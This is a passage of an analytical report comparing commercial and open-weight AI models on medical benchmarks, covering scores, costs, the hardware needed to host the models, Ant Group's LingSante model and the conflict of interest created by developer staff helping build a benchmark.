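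*InclusionMed* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 45.4% in psychiatry and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.6%, although their overall index scores are the same. A stricter filter on Fable 5.1 could explain the difference. If so, the commercial average in psychiatry is too low, and the gap in ability between commercial and open-weight models is wider than 28 points.

### Cost and size

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only open-weight model among the five that offer the best score for their cost in *InclusionMed*. DeepSeek charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Argon. A clinic that can accept a score 5 points lower would save a lot.

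Open-weight models aren't always cheaper. Kimi K3 cost $1.51 per task and scored 37.9, while OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.064 and scored 36.9. These cost estimates include only the makers' charges for tokens, and exclude tools and, on four of the five benchmarks, failed attempts.

Running the largest models in-house is difficult. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its weights take up about 2,800 GB at 8 bits per parameter, more than four times the memory of a machine with eight H100 processors. Most hospitals that want to use Kimi K3 would therefore need a hosting company, and would give up some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive. Qwen3.8 27B, the best model in the table that would fit on one ordinary graphics workstation, scored 27.8, 21 points behind Gemini 4 Argon.

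### Ant Group's medical model

A newer open-weight model, Ling-3.1-flash, may already have overtaken DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, launched this general-purpose model in September 2026 with 560 billion parameters, about 25 billion of them active for each token (TechNode, *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters*, 2026). It released the weights in October (TechNode, *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model*, 2026).

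On 23 November, Ant released a medical version with downloadable weights, LingSante-3.1-flash. 涂 (2026) reports in *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型LingSante-3.1-flash* that it ranks first among open models on the InclusionMed Index, but does not give its score, so it is unclear how far it still trails the leading commercial models. To rank first, it would have to score higher than DeepSeek's 43.7, assuming the index has not changed since its first release.

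The Hugging Face page for inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash* describes training for medical reasoning, evidence research and long tasks, which are close to what the index measures. At 8 bits per weight, the model needs about 560 GB of memory. It would just fit on a machine with eight H100s, so a large hospital could run it without a hosting company.

Ant Group also has a stake in the test. More than 20 people credited in *InclusionMed* work for the company, and one sits on its advisory committee. The first release of the index included no Ling model, and nothing suggests the team gave Ant early access to the private cases. But a developer whose staff help build a benchmark knows better than its competitors what it rewards. HealthBench Professional raises the same concern about OpenAI. Results from testers with no connection to either company would be stronger evidence.

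### Artificial Analysis's health index

Artificial Analysis has no stake in any of these models and runs all its tests itself. The top three entries on its *Healthcare & Medical Index* all come from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum reasoning setting and 56 at the next one down, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 54.

The index covers some of what *InclusionMed* leaves out. Factual questions about health make up 25% of the score, and another 10% depends on how rarely a model makes up an answer. Open-weight models did much worse than commercial ones on the firm's general version of that test in April 2026. A further 15% comes from questions about long medical records, graded by a panel of three judges from different companies.

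The other half of the score comes from general tests of office work, software tools and reasoning, only some of which resemble a clinician's job. A model could therefore lead the health index because it is good at handling business documents. A hospital choosing a model to answer doctors' questions would learn more from the separate scores for health knowledge and made-up answers than from the total.
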